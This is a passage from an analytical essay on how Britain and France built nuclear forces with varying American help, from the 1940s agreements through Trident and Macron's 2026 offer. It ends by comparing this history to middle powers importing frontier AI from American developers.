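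Brown finds that Britain had contingency plans for making plutonium as early as September 1945, eleven months before Truman signed the McMahon Act. Many accounts nevertheless treat the British bomb as a response to the Act, and Freedman (2025), in *Europe’s Nuclear Deterrent*, writes that the end of the partnership in 1946 led Britain to develop its own weapons. The Act did remove the alternative of continued partnership. Arneson lists the British plans among the reasons the Americans rethought the relationship after the war, so each government's decision seems to have reinforced the other's.

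On the whole, Britain did not build the bomb to do without the United States. A commentary on the official papers, also from the British Academy, finds almost no trace in them of "straight Gaullisme", its term for the belief that a great nation should not put its ultimate trust in anyone else. Attlee's government kept asking for American help while it was developing the bomb.

### What Britain gave up in 1948

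Britain still had uranium ore that the Americans badly wanted. Under an arrangement of July 1946, the two countries divided new ore equally, most of it from the Belgian Congo. Britain had little use for its half yet and had stockpiled about 3,200 tons by the end of 1947, while the American bomb programme was running short.

Talks opened in Washington in December 1947. The American side wanted the ore and an end to the consent clause. In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, a draft of his report to Congress's atomic committee, Lovett (1948) recalls that the British arrived with Cabinet instructions not to ship any of the stockpile. Halfway through, they flew home to consult and came back ready to agree. The result, on 7 January 1948, was a Combined Policy Committee minute called a *modus vivendi*, or working arrangement. Lovett's lawyers had assured him that it would not need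 a Senate vote.

The *modus vivendi* replaced the Quebec Agreement. Britain gave up its right of consent and agreed to run down its uranium stock to what its own projects needed. The United States would take all the uranium the Congo produced for two years, plus 250 tons already on their way to Britain. In return, the Americans agreed to share information in nine areas, as far as the McMahon Act allowed. Britain also seems to have regained its freedom in civil nuclear power, since the President's right to set terms lapsed with the old agreement. Lovett said frankly of the exchange of information, "We stand to learn more than we give." Arneson later confirmed that the Americans had been more restrictive in practice than Britain would have liked.

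It is harder to establish whether Britain also gave up the veto in return for Marshall Aid, the American programme to rebuild Europe, which Congress was about to debate. In 1954 a British MP asked Churchill about a claim in Senator Vandenberg's published papers that surrendering the veto had been a condition of the money. Churchill avoided the question, according to Hansard. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) offer indirect support. Lovett told the meeting that his government had brought the talks forward to keep the subject out of the debate on European recovery, but he mentioned no condition. Still, Britain needed the money, and its negotiators almost certainly saw the connection.

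Attlee tried to regain some of what Britain had lost during the Korean War, after a remark by Truman to the press suggested that he was considering using the bomb. At the White House on 7 December 1950, Truman assured Attlee that he would not consider it without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether to put this in writing. Truman said no, because writing a man's word down did not make it any better. *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* records the exchange. It existed in a single copy, to which Arneson later attached an account of what followed. Truman's advisers persuaded him to correct himself the next day, and the final communiqué expressed only a desire to keep Attlee informed. American officials then asked the British to delete the original promise from their minutes, and the British removed it from the copy they handed over but kept it in their own.

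In seven years, Britain had gone from having a right of consent to having a promise of consultation that lasted one day. Presidents had made all the failed promises without Congress. Leopold Aschenbrenner models his proposed coalition of democracies to build superintelligence on the Quebec Agreement, but an ally joining such a coalition would be wise to insist on legislation as well as a president's promise.

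Britain also became more exposed to attack as its influence shrank. The United States had stationed bombers there since the Berlin airlift of 1948 without an agreed formula for their use, and the British government did not know the American war plan. In a war, the Soviet Union might well have bombed Britain because of the American bases.

### From the first British test to the treaty of 1958

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and Britain responded by asking the United States for complete collaboration, including on weapons. The request was already unlikely to succeed, and it became hopeless in February 1950, when the public learned that Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist in the British programme, had passed secrets from Los Alamos to Moscow. Donald Maclean, who had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington, defected the next year. He had signed the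 minutes of the December 1947 meeting as one of the committee's secretaries.

Churchill returned to office in 1951 unsure whether Britain needed a stock of bombs. He suggested that it "should have the art rather than the article", meaning the knowledge without the weapons, but Cherwell talked him out of this. Churchill then went to Washington in January 1952, expecting to shame the Americans into giving Britain a reasonable share of what they had built partly on British research, but came home with nothing tangible.

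On 3 October 1952 Britain exploded a plutonium device off the coast of Western Australia and became the third nuclear power. This impressed Washington only briefly, because four weeks later the United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to fuse light atoms and releases far more energy than a fission bomb. Churchill's Cabinet agreed in July 1954 to develop one too. Churchill argued that Britain needed the most modern weapons to keep its influence as a world power, including over the United States, and to help prevent a major war. Brown finds that British leaders feared American adventurism as well as Soviet attack.

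Production was slow, and Britain had only 14 atomic bombs in 1956. In 1957 the United States began to provide bombs for British aircraft as a stopgap, under a scheme called Project E. These bombs stayed in American custody, so for a time the Royal Air Force carried both British bombs, which Britain could use on its own decision, and American bombs, which it could not. Britain successfully tested its own hydrogen bomb in November 1957, in the test known as Grapple X, and in April 1958 it tested an improved design that got most of its power from fusion.

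The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. It allows them to exchange secret information about nuclear weapon design and submarine reactors, and it let Britain buy a complete American submarine reactor. A 1959 amendment also allowed the transfer of nuclear materials and the non-nuclear parts of weapons. The agreement does not cover finished warheads, so Britain still has to make its own, but it can use American data, materials and components. Britain also gained use of the American test site in Nevada, where it carried out 24 underground tests between 1962 and 1991 and shared the results.

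Freedman attributes the Americans' change of mind to British progress, which by 1958 was enough for the United States to renew the partnership. Brown gives more weight to Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. It showed that Soviet rockets were better than Americans had supposed, and made President Eisenhower worry about the safety of his own nuclear forces. Relations between Britain and the United States had been at a post-war low after Suez a year earlier, but the new prime minister, Harold Macmillan, was a friend of Eisenhower's from the war. He wrote to suggest pooling their efforts against the Russians and was soon in Washington.

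The dates support Brown on the timing. Eisenhower and Macmillan issued their Declaration of Common Purpose, which promised a new start, on 25 October 1957, three weeks after Sputnik. Britain's Grapple X hydrogen bomb test came two weeks later, so its success cannot have prompted the Declaration. Eisenhower had also thought for years that the McMahon Act was unfair to allies, but had managed to do little about it.

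But Sputnik alarmed the whole of NATO, and only Britain got these terms. Freedman's explanation accounts for this better. When Congress amended the law in July 1958, it allowed the exchange of weapon designs only with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons itself. Britain was the only ally that had, and it had two successful hydrogen bomb designs by the time Congress voted. A Soviet success therefore made the exchange possible, but a country without its own weapons programme would not have qualified.

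### Skybolt and the bargain at Nassau

Britain now had good warheads, but its ageing bombers would soon struggle to get past Soviet defences. In 1960 the government cancelled Blue Streak, its own ballistic missile, and chose an American one called Skybolt, which a bomber could launch from a safe distance.

The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, cancelled Skybolt in late 1962. The missile was costly and had done badly in tests, and the United States had better ones for its own use. Britain had no replacement. McNamara had also given a speech that year dismissing small independent nuclear forces as "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence and lacking in credibility". He claimed that he meant the French, but Freedman writes that the cancellation looked to the British like an effort to push them out of the nuclear business. Whatever McNamara intended, the case shows that a supplier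 can leave a customer stranded without any quarrel, simply by losing interest in the product.

Macmillan met President Kennedy at Nassau in the Bahamas that December. Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles, which were fired from submarines, and Britain would build the submarines and the warheads. In return, Britain would use the force to defend the Western alliance "in all circumstances", though Macmillan insisted on an exception for cases "where Her Majesty's Government may decide that supreme national interests are at stake". Kennedy made a similar offer to France, which declined.

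Freedman remarks that it is hard to think of a situation in which a government might use nuclear weapons without supreme national interests being at stake. The exception therefore covers practically every case that matters, and the British government alone decides when it applies. The Quebec Agreement of 1943 had given Britain a say in how the Americans used their bombs, but Britain lost that say in less than five years. At Nassau it instead obtained the power to decide on its own whether to use American-built missiles, and it still has that power.

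The Polaris Sales Agreement of April 1963 formalised the bargain. The United States agreed to supply missiles without warheads, along with launching equipment and continuing support. Britain paid the American price plus 5 per cent towards development costs. The first British Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1968.

The purpose of the force was largely political. British leaders seldom tried to name a war in which they would act without the United States, and they had trouble when they did. They wanted what they called a seat at the top table, and the purchase kept them in every important conversation about nuclear strategy and arms control. They also argued that even if Moscow wrongly supposed that Washington would not fight, it would still have to reckon with a second centre of decision in London. Kippen (2025), in *UK-French Nuclear Cooperation in a New Nuclear Age*, quotes McNamara as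 saying that London had accepted the status of "junior partner in the firm". According to the British Academy's commentary, some in the Cabinet had serious doubts in both 1962 and 1972.

American help also limited Britain's choice of other partners. While in opposition, Edward Heath had spoken of combining the British and French nuclear forces and holding them in trust for Europe. When he became prime minister in 1970 and began exploratory talks with the French, the 1958 agreement restricted what his officials could say about sensitive matters.

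### Trident and the agreement without an end date

A borrower has to follow the supplier's timetable or pay for its own upgrades. When the US Navy replaced Polaris with a newer missile in the 1970s, Britain kept Polaris and developed its own upgrade, Chevaline, to get its warheads past the defences around Moscow. In 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government chose an early version of the American Trident missile, but the United States then decided to move to a larger version, Trident II, and Britain switched its order to match in 1982. The two governments extended the Polaris Sales Agreement, which still governs the supply, to cover Trident.

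Officially, Trident was not insurance against the United States turning isolationist. Francis Pym, the defence secretary, mentioned that idea in 1980 only to dismiss it. Freedman nevertheless detects it as an undercurrent throughout the British debate. Ministers had a good reason to keep quiet about it, since they were asking the United States for the missiles.

The part of the 1958 agreement that covers nuclear materials and weapon parts had an end date, which the two governments repeatedly extended, most recently for ten years at a time. In 2024 they amended the agreement to remove that date, so a hostile president or Congress can no longer end this cooperation by letting it lapse. But the change does not oblige the United States to supply any particular component, and it does not cover the missiles, which come under the Polaris Sales Agreement.

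### What Britain has today, and for how long

Britain owns four Vanguard-class submarines, each with 16 missile tubes, and is building four Dreadnought-class submarines with 12 tubes each to replace them. It also owns its warheads. In 2021 the government capped them at 260, but Kippen notes that it no longer publishes figures for the stockpile or for the warheads and missiles at sea. Freedman describes both the warhead and the submarine programmes as integrated with America's, so the phrase "its own warheads" needs some qualification.

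British submarines collect their missiles from the shared stock in Georgia, then go to Coulport in Scotland, where British staff fit the warheads. The missiles go back to the United States for major servicing, and Britain has no plant that could do the work. In June 2025 the government announced that it would buy 12 F-35A aircraft, which can carry American nuclear bombs. Freedman had already judged that this option would add to Britain's dependence, because the United States would have to release the bombs.

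The *Guardian* estimated that the submarine force could run for months at best if the United States withdrew its support. Freedman thinks Britain would face difficulties after about six months, mainly with the submarines, which come off patrol for long refits. He thinks Britain could find a way round the loss of American support, but only with time and at considerable expense.

These estimates are closer than they look, because the *Guardian* was estimating when the force would fail and Freedman when the trouble would start. How long the force would last probably depends on how many serviced missiles are already aboard British submarines when support ends, and on what spare parts Britain has stored. The government keeps such details secret, so outsiders cannot check either estimate. Whether the United States gave notice would also matter. Losing support would not affect a submarine already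 at sea, whose crew could still launch its missiles if the Prime Minister ordered it.

Replacing what was lost would take far longer than six months. Freedman points out that even a fifth submarine, of a type Britain is already building, would not be ready until the 2030s. Britain has not built a long-range ballistic missile since it gave up Blue Streak, and a new one would presumably take at least as long as the submarine. On either estimate, the force would be in trouble years before a British substitute was ready.

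## France: a national nuclear force and its American help

French physicists were among the first to see that uranium might be used to make a bomb. In May 1939, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and three colleagues secretly registered three patents, including the first ever on a chain reaction in uranium and another on explosive charges (Billaud and Journé, *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb*, 2008). When Germany overran France a year later, two of the four, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, escaped to Britain with most of the world's heavy water, which slows neutrons in some reactors. They and several other French scientists later worked at the wartime laboratory in Montreal.

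The French government had no share in the atomic work that French scientists were doing in Montreal. The Quebec Agreement's rule on third parties kept France out, and the Americans were especially wary of the French because Joliot-Curie was a communist. In July 1944, three of the Montreal scientists told General de Gaulle about the bomb anyway, in a private conversation of a few minutes in Ottawa. In October 1945, as head of the provisional government, he founded a French atomic energy commission, the CEA.

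### The preparations before de Gaulle's return

The short-lived parliamentary governments of the Fourth Republic took most of the preparatory decisions for the French bomb. De Gaulle, who usually gets the credit, resigned in January 1946 and stayed out of office until June 1958. In 1952 parliament approved a plan to build plutonium reactors at Marcoule, on the Rhône. The plan provided for the hardest part of a weapon without committing France to build one, so France began to acquire a latent capability before any government had decided to use it.

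Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France secretly launched a military programme in 1954, according to *Les Défis de la Dimension Européenne*. The CEA opened a weapons office with five employees, including Billaud. The programme had little support, as France was paying for colonial wars and both the United States and most scientists opposed a bomb. Billaud and Journé credit the CEA's unusual autonomy with keeping the work going through changes of government.

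The founders of the French nuclear programme intended to stay in the Western alliance. *European Deterrence at a Crossroads* (Chevreuil, 2025) describes the programme of 1954 as a hedge inside NATO, in case the American nuclear guarantee weakened. That possibility began to look more serious in 1956.

### Suez and its two lessons

In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the mostly British- and French-owned company that ran the Suez Canal. Britain, France and Israel secretly agreed that Israel would attack Egypt and that Britain and France would then intervene, supposedly to separate the two sides. Israel attacked on 29 October, and British and French paratroopers landed on 5 November. The Soviet Union hinted at rocket attacks on London and Paris. The United States, which had not been told of the plan, refused to support the pound until Britain agreed to stop.

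Britain gave way on 6 November. The French prime minister, Guy Mollet, wanted to go on, but the French troops were under British command and could not continue alone. Washington and London had therefore both let France down on the same day.

The British government concluded that it must never again act against the United States on anything so important. Harold Macmillan, who became prime minister two months later, worked to repair the relationship, and by July 1958 Britain had the Mutual Defence Agreement. French leaders concluded that an ally will protect you only while its interests match yours. The two countries reacted differently partly because Britain already had a bomb and a wartime partnership to revive, while France had neither.

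Suez removed much of the resistance to the French programme, which had already begun. Prime Minister Guy Mollet had come to office sceptical of a French bomb, but in February 1957, three months after the ceasefire, the CEA turned its small weapons office into a full department, which soon employed 600 people. In April 1958 a later prime minister, Félix Gaillard, ordered preparations for a test in early 1960. De Gaulle returned to power seven weeks later and confirmed the date.

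### De Gaulle's argument

De Gaulle told officers at the École militaire in November 1959 that France's defence had to be French. Any war France had to fight must be its own, he said, though it would probably fight alongside allies. At a press conference in January 1963, he argued that American nuclear weapons had protected Europe while the United States could strike the Soviet Union without being struck in return. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, he reasoned, any president would have to think first of his own country's survival. He concluded that nobody, in America or elsewhere, could now say whether, when or how the United States would use its nuclear weapons to defend Europe.

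De Gaulle thought that any state would hesitate to sacrifice its cities for another, however sincere its promises, so his argument did not accuse the Americans of bad faith. He had already raised his doubts with President Kennedy in Paris in May 1961. People often reduce the argument to whether an American president would give up New York to save Paris.

The United States answered that it had hundreds of thousands of troops stationed in Europe, so a Soviet attack would kill Americans from the first day and draw their country in. That made the guarantee more believable but not certain, and de Gaulle objected to the uncertainty. A French force could not provide certainty either, because a French president who fired at Moscow could expect the Soviet Union to destroy France. The supporters' theory of why even a small French arsenal would deter an attack depended on France threatening to retaliate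 only for attacks on itself.

De Gaulle first tried to gain a say over the American weapons. In September 1958 he proposed that the United States, Britain and France form a directorate to jointly decide strategy, including the use of nuclear weapons. This would have given France something close to the right of consent that Britain had surrendered ten years earlier, and the Americans did not want to grant such a right again.

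### Building the force

Marcoule's first reactor started up in January 1956, and two larger ones followed. France became the fourth nuclear power on 13 February 1960, when it exploded a 65-kiloton plutonium device in the Algerian Sahara, about four times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

Highly enriched uranium took longer. France built a plant at Pierrelatte, near Marcoule, that used the same method as America's K-25 plant and produced its first weapons-grade uranium in 1967. The first part of the nuclear force, Mirage IV jet bombers carrying plutonium bombs, had already entered service in 1964.

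France exploded its first hydrogen bomb on 24 August 1968, eight and a half years after its first nuclear test. Britain took about five years to make the same step, and China took less than three. Billaud and Journé blame the defence ministry, which worried about the cost and preferred simpler weapons that would be ready for the planned bombers and missiles. De Gaulle seems to have accepted the delay. When a minister said in 1962 that 1970 was a long way off, he answered that "these types of things take a lot of time". Billaud had reason to blame the ministry, because he directed the main weapon-design centre for four of those years, but the hydrogen bomb does receive little attention in the planning laws he cites.

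Billaud and Journé also acknowledge that a tip from a foreign source brought the test forward. Historians usually identify the source as William Cook, who had helped to lead Britain's hydrogen bomb programme. French scientists had done the work, but the source told them which idea was right.

France's land-based missiles entered service in 1971 in silos on the Plateau d'Albion in Provence, and its first missile submarine went on patrol in 1972. The submarines received hydrogen warheads only in 1976. Within twelve years of its first nuclear test, a country of about 50 million people had bombers, land missiles and submarines. Billaud and Journé suggest that paying for all three was a waste.

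### Why France refused Polaris

In December 1962, Kennedy offered France Polaris missiles on terms like those he had agreed with Macmillan at Nassau. France could not have used the missiles because, as de Gaulle said at his January 1963 press conference, it had no submarines to launch them and no hydrogen warheads to put on them. Britain could build both with American help under the 1958 agreement, but the offer to France included no such help with warheads, so it was worth much less to France than the Nassau terms were to Britain.

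It might also have been hard to improve the offer. Kennedy's administration considered selling France a nuclear submarine, but TIME reported that Congress's atomic energy committee was "dead set" against sharing nuclear knowledge with France. Its chairman, Chet Holifield, objected to giving secrets to countries with unstable politics and doubtful security. France had exploded a bomb by then. Britain had needed a weapons programme to get American help, but having a programme did not oblige the United States to help France.

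De Gaulle had another reason to refuse the offer, which would have remained even if the Americans had included warheads. Under the Nassau terms, the buyer assigned its force to NATO. Macmillan thought the exception for supreme national interests gave him all the independence he needed, because it left him the right to decide. De Gaulle could accept that reading of the clause and still object, because he thought submarines tied into the plans and communications of an American-led command might be impossible to withdraw in the few hours that mattered in a crisis.

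In March 1966 de Gaulle told President Johnson that France was leaving NATO's integrated military command, and he asked American forces to leave French soil. France stayed in the alliance, and in his letter, printed in *Documents on French withdrawal from NATO*, de Gaulle acknowledged the essential American role in Western security and said that France expected to remain a party to the treaty. French forces had been able to count on American short-range nuclear weapons under NATO's arrangements, as German forces still do. Billaud and Journé report that the French army and air force expected to lose these weapons because of the withdrawal. France later developed its own.

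### Tankers, uranium and the policy of 1964

The American position was less consistent than either government's speeches suggested. President Eisenhower was willing to share nuclear technology with France, but the law prevented him and his Secretary of State preferred to stall. Kennedy worried most about Germany, and warned Macmillan that helping France would make the Germans significantly more likely to want nuclear weapons too (Burr, 2011, *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help*).

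The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (April 1964) formalized US opposition to the French national nuclear force. It barred any government or company help that would significantly affect the "timing, quality or costs" of French warheads or of a French national delivery system. It exempted forces committed to NATO under the Nassau formula, so the policy did not affect Britain.

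Yet the Mirage IV could not reach most Soviet targets without refuelling in the air, and France had no suitable tanker. The United States sold it twelve Boeing C-135s, about one for every four bombers, with deliveries starting in 1964, the year of the memorandum. Washington had agreed to the sale earlier, but the tankers were plainly part of a national delivery system. For its first seven years, the French nuclear force consisted of bombers that needed these American-built aircraft to reach most of their potential Soviet targets. France owned and flew the tankers itself, so the United States could not have grounded them immediately, though it could have stopped selling parts.

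Under a 1959 agreement, the United States also supplied enriched uranium for a land-based prototype of a French submarine reactor, when Pierrelatte could not yet produce any. By late 1964, France had been waiting since June for another 63 kilograms. Secretary of State Dean Rusk urged quick approval in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant*. He wrote that a refusal would cause the French only minor technical inconvenience, but that they would see it as the United States going back on a firm commitment. He seems to have given the written agreement more weight than the new policy.

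### The computers France could not buy

Rusk's letter left two other requests undecided, both for computers. Weapon designers use computers to simulate explosions they cannot test, and American companies made the best machines. No treaty required the United States to sell them, and over the next two years it refused export licences for large computers intended for the French weapons laboratories. An exchange of letters between the US Treasury Secretary, Henry Fowler, and the French finance minister, Michel Debré, established that France could import advanced American computers but not use them to design nuclear weapons.

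In 1966 de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul, a state programme to create a French computer industry. The plan merged several firms into a national manufacturer, CII, and founded a public research institute. The refused licences were one cause of the plan, though accounts often present it simply as a response to them. The government was already alarmed in 1964, when the American company General Electric took control of Machines Bull, France's leading computer maker.

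The embargo was incomplete. In 1965 Billaud's laboratory ran its hydrogen bomb calculations on an IBM Stretch, one of the most powerful American machines of its day. The Plan Calcul did not give the weapons laboratories a replacement. CII's first large computer was an American design made under licence, and in 1975 the French government decided to merge the company with a partly American-owned rival.

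That same year the French weapons programme was again trying to buy an American computer. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* describes how the rules had broken down. Henry Kissinger had told the French that he would look favourably on a request for a CDC 7600, made by Control Data, and the Pentagon had indicated that there would be no problem. The French ordered one, but other officials refused to grant the licence because the 1964 memorandum still forbade it. IBM found out and complained, since the government had told it in 1974 not to pursue a similar sale.

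In May 1976, Kissinger asked for an exception in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*. He argued that France's programme was so advanced that refusing the sale would achieve little. The French might combine several of the smaller American computers they already had, and would keep developing their weapons anyway, perhaps somewhat more slowly. He also hoped to use the sale to win French cooperation on limiting exports of civil nuclear technology. Ford marked no decision on the memorandum.

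This part of the French story is the closest parallel to today's controls on AI chips because it also concerns American computing equipment with both civilian and military uses. The refusals delayed France and prompted a national industrial programme, but they did not prevent the hydrogen bomb. The weapons laboratories still depended on American suppliers despite the programme. But a computer that France already owned remained useful because the United States could not switch it off.

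### Secret advice from Washington

In 1989 the political scientist Richard Ullman reported in *Foreign Policy* magazine that the United States had secretly been helping France with missiles and warheads since 1973. His account, written after he interviewed more than 100 former officials, challenged the French nuclear force's long-standing reputation for being entirely home-grown.

American records released since then largely support his account but date the start of American help earlier. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* shows that the French armaments ministry asked for help with missiles at the end of 1969. President Georges Pompidou met President Nixon in February 1970 and admitted that French missiles might not reach their targets. Nixon decided to be "forthcoming". He and Kissinger, then his national security adviser, thought a better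 French force would strengthen the West against the Soviet Union.

In March 1971 Nixon approved what his staff called minimal aid. The United States would help France make its existing missiles more reliable but not develop new ones. The French sent summaries of their technical problems, on anything from rocket engines to electrical connectors, and American specialists replied with advice. Separate talks on preventing accidents and unauthorised use began in 1972. American officials could explain the principles of the locks on their own weapons but were not supposed to give the details.

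Ullman's most startling claim was that American scientists gave France "negative guidance" on warheads. Because the Atomic Energy Act restricted the transfer of weapon designs, they would listen to French ideas and say which were wrong. The French defence minister, Robert Galley, asked for this in the summer of 1973, and Kissinger described to him how it would work. But the released papers do not show that France ever received it. According to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze* (1975), the Americans told a French official in November 1975 that, because of the Act, they had not authorised help with the warhead's trigger. Ullman's sources may still be right about later years, or about what scientists told one another informally, but French law keeps the French records closed.

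Kissinger meant to use the help as leverage. He told colleagues that he wanted to make Galley "drool" while giving him little for the time being, and he hoped that French rivalry with Britain would keep Western Europe from uniting against the United States. After France and the United States fell out over the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, an American envoy warned Galley that French policy was removing the political basis for cooperation. Galley's new requests then made no progress for more than a year, though help already under way continued. *Memorandum From President Ford to Secretary of Defense Schlesinger* extended the programme in June 1975 to France's next generation of missiles, including the submarine-launched M-4.

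French submarines and land missiles stayed in service throughout the quarrel. A supplier that withholds advice can delay the next missile, but it cannot take back what it has already explained. If the United States had stopped servicing British missiles, Britain's existing force would have begun to deteriorate.

Opinions differ on how much France needed the help. John Foster, the Pentagon official who ran the talks, called the French effort the "worst nuclear program in the world", while Ullman's sources thought it highly sophisticated. The French said American advice on missiles saved them time and money. The French account fits the record best, since France had tested a hydrogen bomb and was close to deploying its missiles before the advice began.

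Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon official, and Daniel Skeffington of King's College London use this history in Engelsberg Ideas' *The problem with a French-led European deterrent* to question whether France's force is more sovereign than Britain's. They write, wrongly, that Paris has never acknowledged the assistance. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reported that the French defence ministry confirmed it within days of Ullman's article, while denying that French forces depended on foreign technology or that the help affected French decisions. The documents support that denial with regard to decisions and upkeep, but not the older claim that France built its nuclear force entirely alone.

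### An owner offers protection to others

France returned to NATO's integrated command in 2009 but still stays out of the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group, where the other members discuss nuclear policy. It has moved closer to Britain instead. In 1995 the two governments declared that any threat to the vital interests of one would also threaten those of the other. In the Northwood Declaration of July 2025 they went further and agreed that both would respond to any extreme threat to Europe, without promising that the response would be nuclear. Their nuclear forces remain independent but can be coordinated, and Kippen notes that the French presidency and the British Cabinet Office will lead the coordination.

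In a March 2026 speech on "forward deterrence", President Macron extended the offer to Germany, Poland, Sweden and other neighbours. Besides the exercises and the temporary deployment of aircraft, he announced that France would build more warheads and stop publishing how many it has. France and Germany set up a steering group. Cameron (2026), in *How Feasible Is a European Nuclear Deterrent Without Washington?*, calls this the most detailed European response so far to doubts about the American guarantee. Cameron also points out that Macron does not intend to replace that guarantee, and that the French president alone decides what counts as a vital interest.

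France is asking its neighbours to trust the kind of promise that de Gaulle would not accept from the United States. A Polish government can ask whether a French president would sacrifice Paris to defend Warsaw. The French promise is somewhat easier to believe than an American one, because France is closer to Poland and would have more to fear from a Russian victory there. But France has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, and its policy may soon change. Jordan Bardella, whose party Rassemblement National hopes to win the presidency in 2027, has said he would refuse to extend nuclear guarantees to allies unless they bought French defence equipment.

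## The case for access on the supplier's terms

Bardella's demand that protected allies buy French weapons is blunter than most, but nuclear help between allies has nearly always come with conditions. The supplier wants influence over the ally's policy and fewer states owning the technology, while the ally wants the capability without the full cost of developing it. An arrangement that gives each side enough of what it wants can last for decades, even if the ally owns very little. Britain got better terms than most allies when it bought Polaris, because it could decide alone whether to fire the missiles.

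### American warheads on allied soil

In March 1957 Eisenhower and Macmillan agreed to station American Thor missiles in eastern England. The United States did not yet have a working missile that could reach the Soviet Union from American soil, but a Thor fired from England could. Britain had no long-range missiles of its own. By 1960 the Royal Air Force had 60 Thors at 20 sites.

British crews operated the missiles, while the United States kept custody of the warheads. To fire one, a British officer had to start the launch with one key and an American officer had to arm the warhead with another, so each government had a veto.

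Britain could veto the use of the missiles but not their withdrawal. In 1962, when the United States had long-range missiles at home, McNamara told Britain that American support for Thor would end in late 1964. The RAF gave up its last Thors in 1963. Turkey had a similar dual-key arrangement for 15 Jupiter missiles. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy secretly promised Moscow that he would remove them, without first asking the Turkish government.

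The arrangement for arming allied aircraft with American bombs lasted longer. NATO leaders agreed in December 1957 to keep a stock of American warheads in Europe, and by the early 1970s there were about 7,000, for aircraft, artillery and short-range missiles. American law required American troops to keep custody of them. In 1960 members of Congress's atomic energy committee toured the bases to check how this worked. At one airfield they found bombs already loaded on German fighters and only one American sentry, armed with a rifle, to stop a pilot from taking off.

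Kennedy ordered electronic locks for the weapons in NATO countries in June 1962. The lock, known as a permissive action link, keeps the arming circuit open until someone enters the right code, and later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts. The codes stay under American control. An ally that seized a locked bomb would have valuable fissile material, but it could not readily set the bomb off. The locks removed only an option the allies were never supposed to have, and they probably made Congress more willing to leave the bombs in Europe.

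Washington saw the bombs partly as a way to keep West Germany from wanting its own. It is hard to tell how much they helped, because West Germany had already promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and it relied on American troops as well as the bombs.

The host countries also wanted a say in how NATO would use the weapons. After plans for a jointly crewed NATO nuclear fleet failed, the alliance set up the Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966. Its ministers discuss deployments, targets and the circumstances in which NATO might use nuclear weapons. The allies' views had some effect through the group. In 1969 its ministers agreed guidelines for the first use of short-range nuclear weapons, and in the late 1970s officials working under it prepared NATO's decision to accept new American missiles in Europe.

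NATO holds that a nuclear mission under its command would need the group's approval as well as the American president's. Members could therefore keep the alliance out of a nuclear strike, but they could not stop the president from using American weapons on his own authority or make him release a bomb he wanted to hold back.

### Atoms for Peace and the treaty bargain

Far more countries received civil nuclear technology than bombs. In a speech to the United Nations in December 1953, Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would provide it for electricity, medicine and farming. Congress loosened the McMahon Act the next year, and under the Atoms for Peace programme the United States provided dozens of countries with research reactors, fuel and training. The recipients promised not to use this help for weapons and agreed to inspections.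 The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, gradually took over most of the inspections.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty turned this collection of separate deals into a general one:

- Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help other states make them.
- Under Article II, the other members promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them.
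- Under Article III, those members accept IAEA safeguards, meaning accounts and inspections of their nuclear material, and suppliers may export such material and the equipment to process it only under safeguards.
- Under Article IV, every member has a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and those able to share it undertake to do so.

In Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear-weapon states also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Many of the treaty's other members think they have broken that promise.

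Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty seems hard to reconcile with American bombs on German aircraft. During the negotiations, the United States told its allies that it would hand nothing over unless it decided to go to war, and that the treaty would then no longer apply. Critics have never liked this reading, but without it the United States and the NATO countries hosting its bombs would probably not have signed.

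India's 1974 nuclear test showed the weakness of trading access for restraint. The device contained plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it had promised peaceful use. Almost every other state did sign, and only North Korea has built a bomb after joining. Access to civil technology does not fully explain that record, since many members had an ally's protection or had never wanted a bomb.

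### The argument for importing AI

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that middle powers should buy frontier AI from American companies under government-negotiated agreements. His argument does not rely on nuclear history.

Leicht first has to show why a middle power needs the best AI when good AI would be cheaper. He argues that firms with weaker systems would lose business to foreign rivals, and that governments could be overwhelmed by AI-written applications and lawsuits. Attackers would use stolen models or ones nearly as good as the best, so defenders would need something at least as good. The security argument is the most convincing, because an attacker's model and a defender's model compete directly. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht conceded that a few months' delay may matter little in manufacturing, where a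 new product can take two years to leave the production line.

He then argues that middle powers are "exceedingly unlikely to develop their own frontier AI systems". They lack the capital, energy, chips and talent, and their most ambitious projects promise only to match what America had a year earlier. A national champion that produces adequate models worries him more than having none, because it fails slowly while ministers tell themselves that they are dealing with the problem. Ministers may also protect it by making public bodies use its products, leaving them with worse tools than their foreign counterparts.

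Leicht does not think ordinary purchases are good enough either. Open-weight models are usually a generation behind, and their developers may stop publishing them. Hosted access depends on young companies that keep changing their prices and products. He therefore wants governments to sign long-term framework agreements with the main developers. These would cover the state's own use and set guarantees for contracts with private firms.

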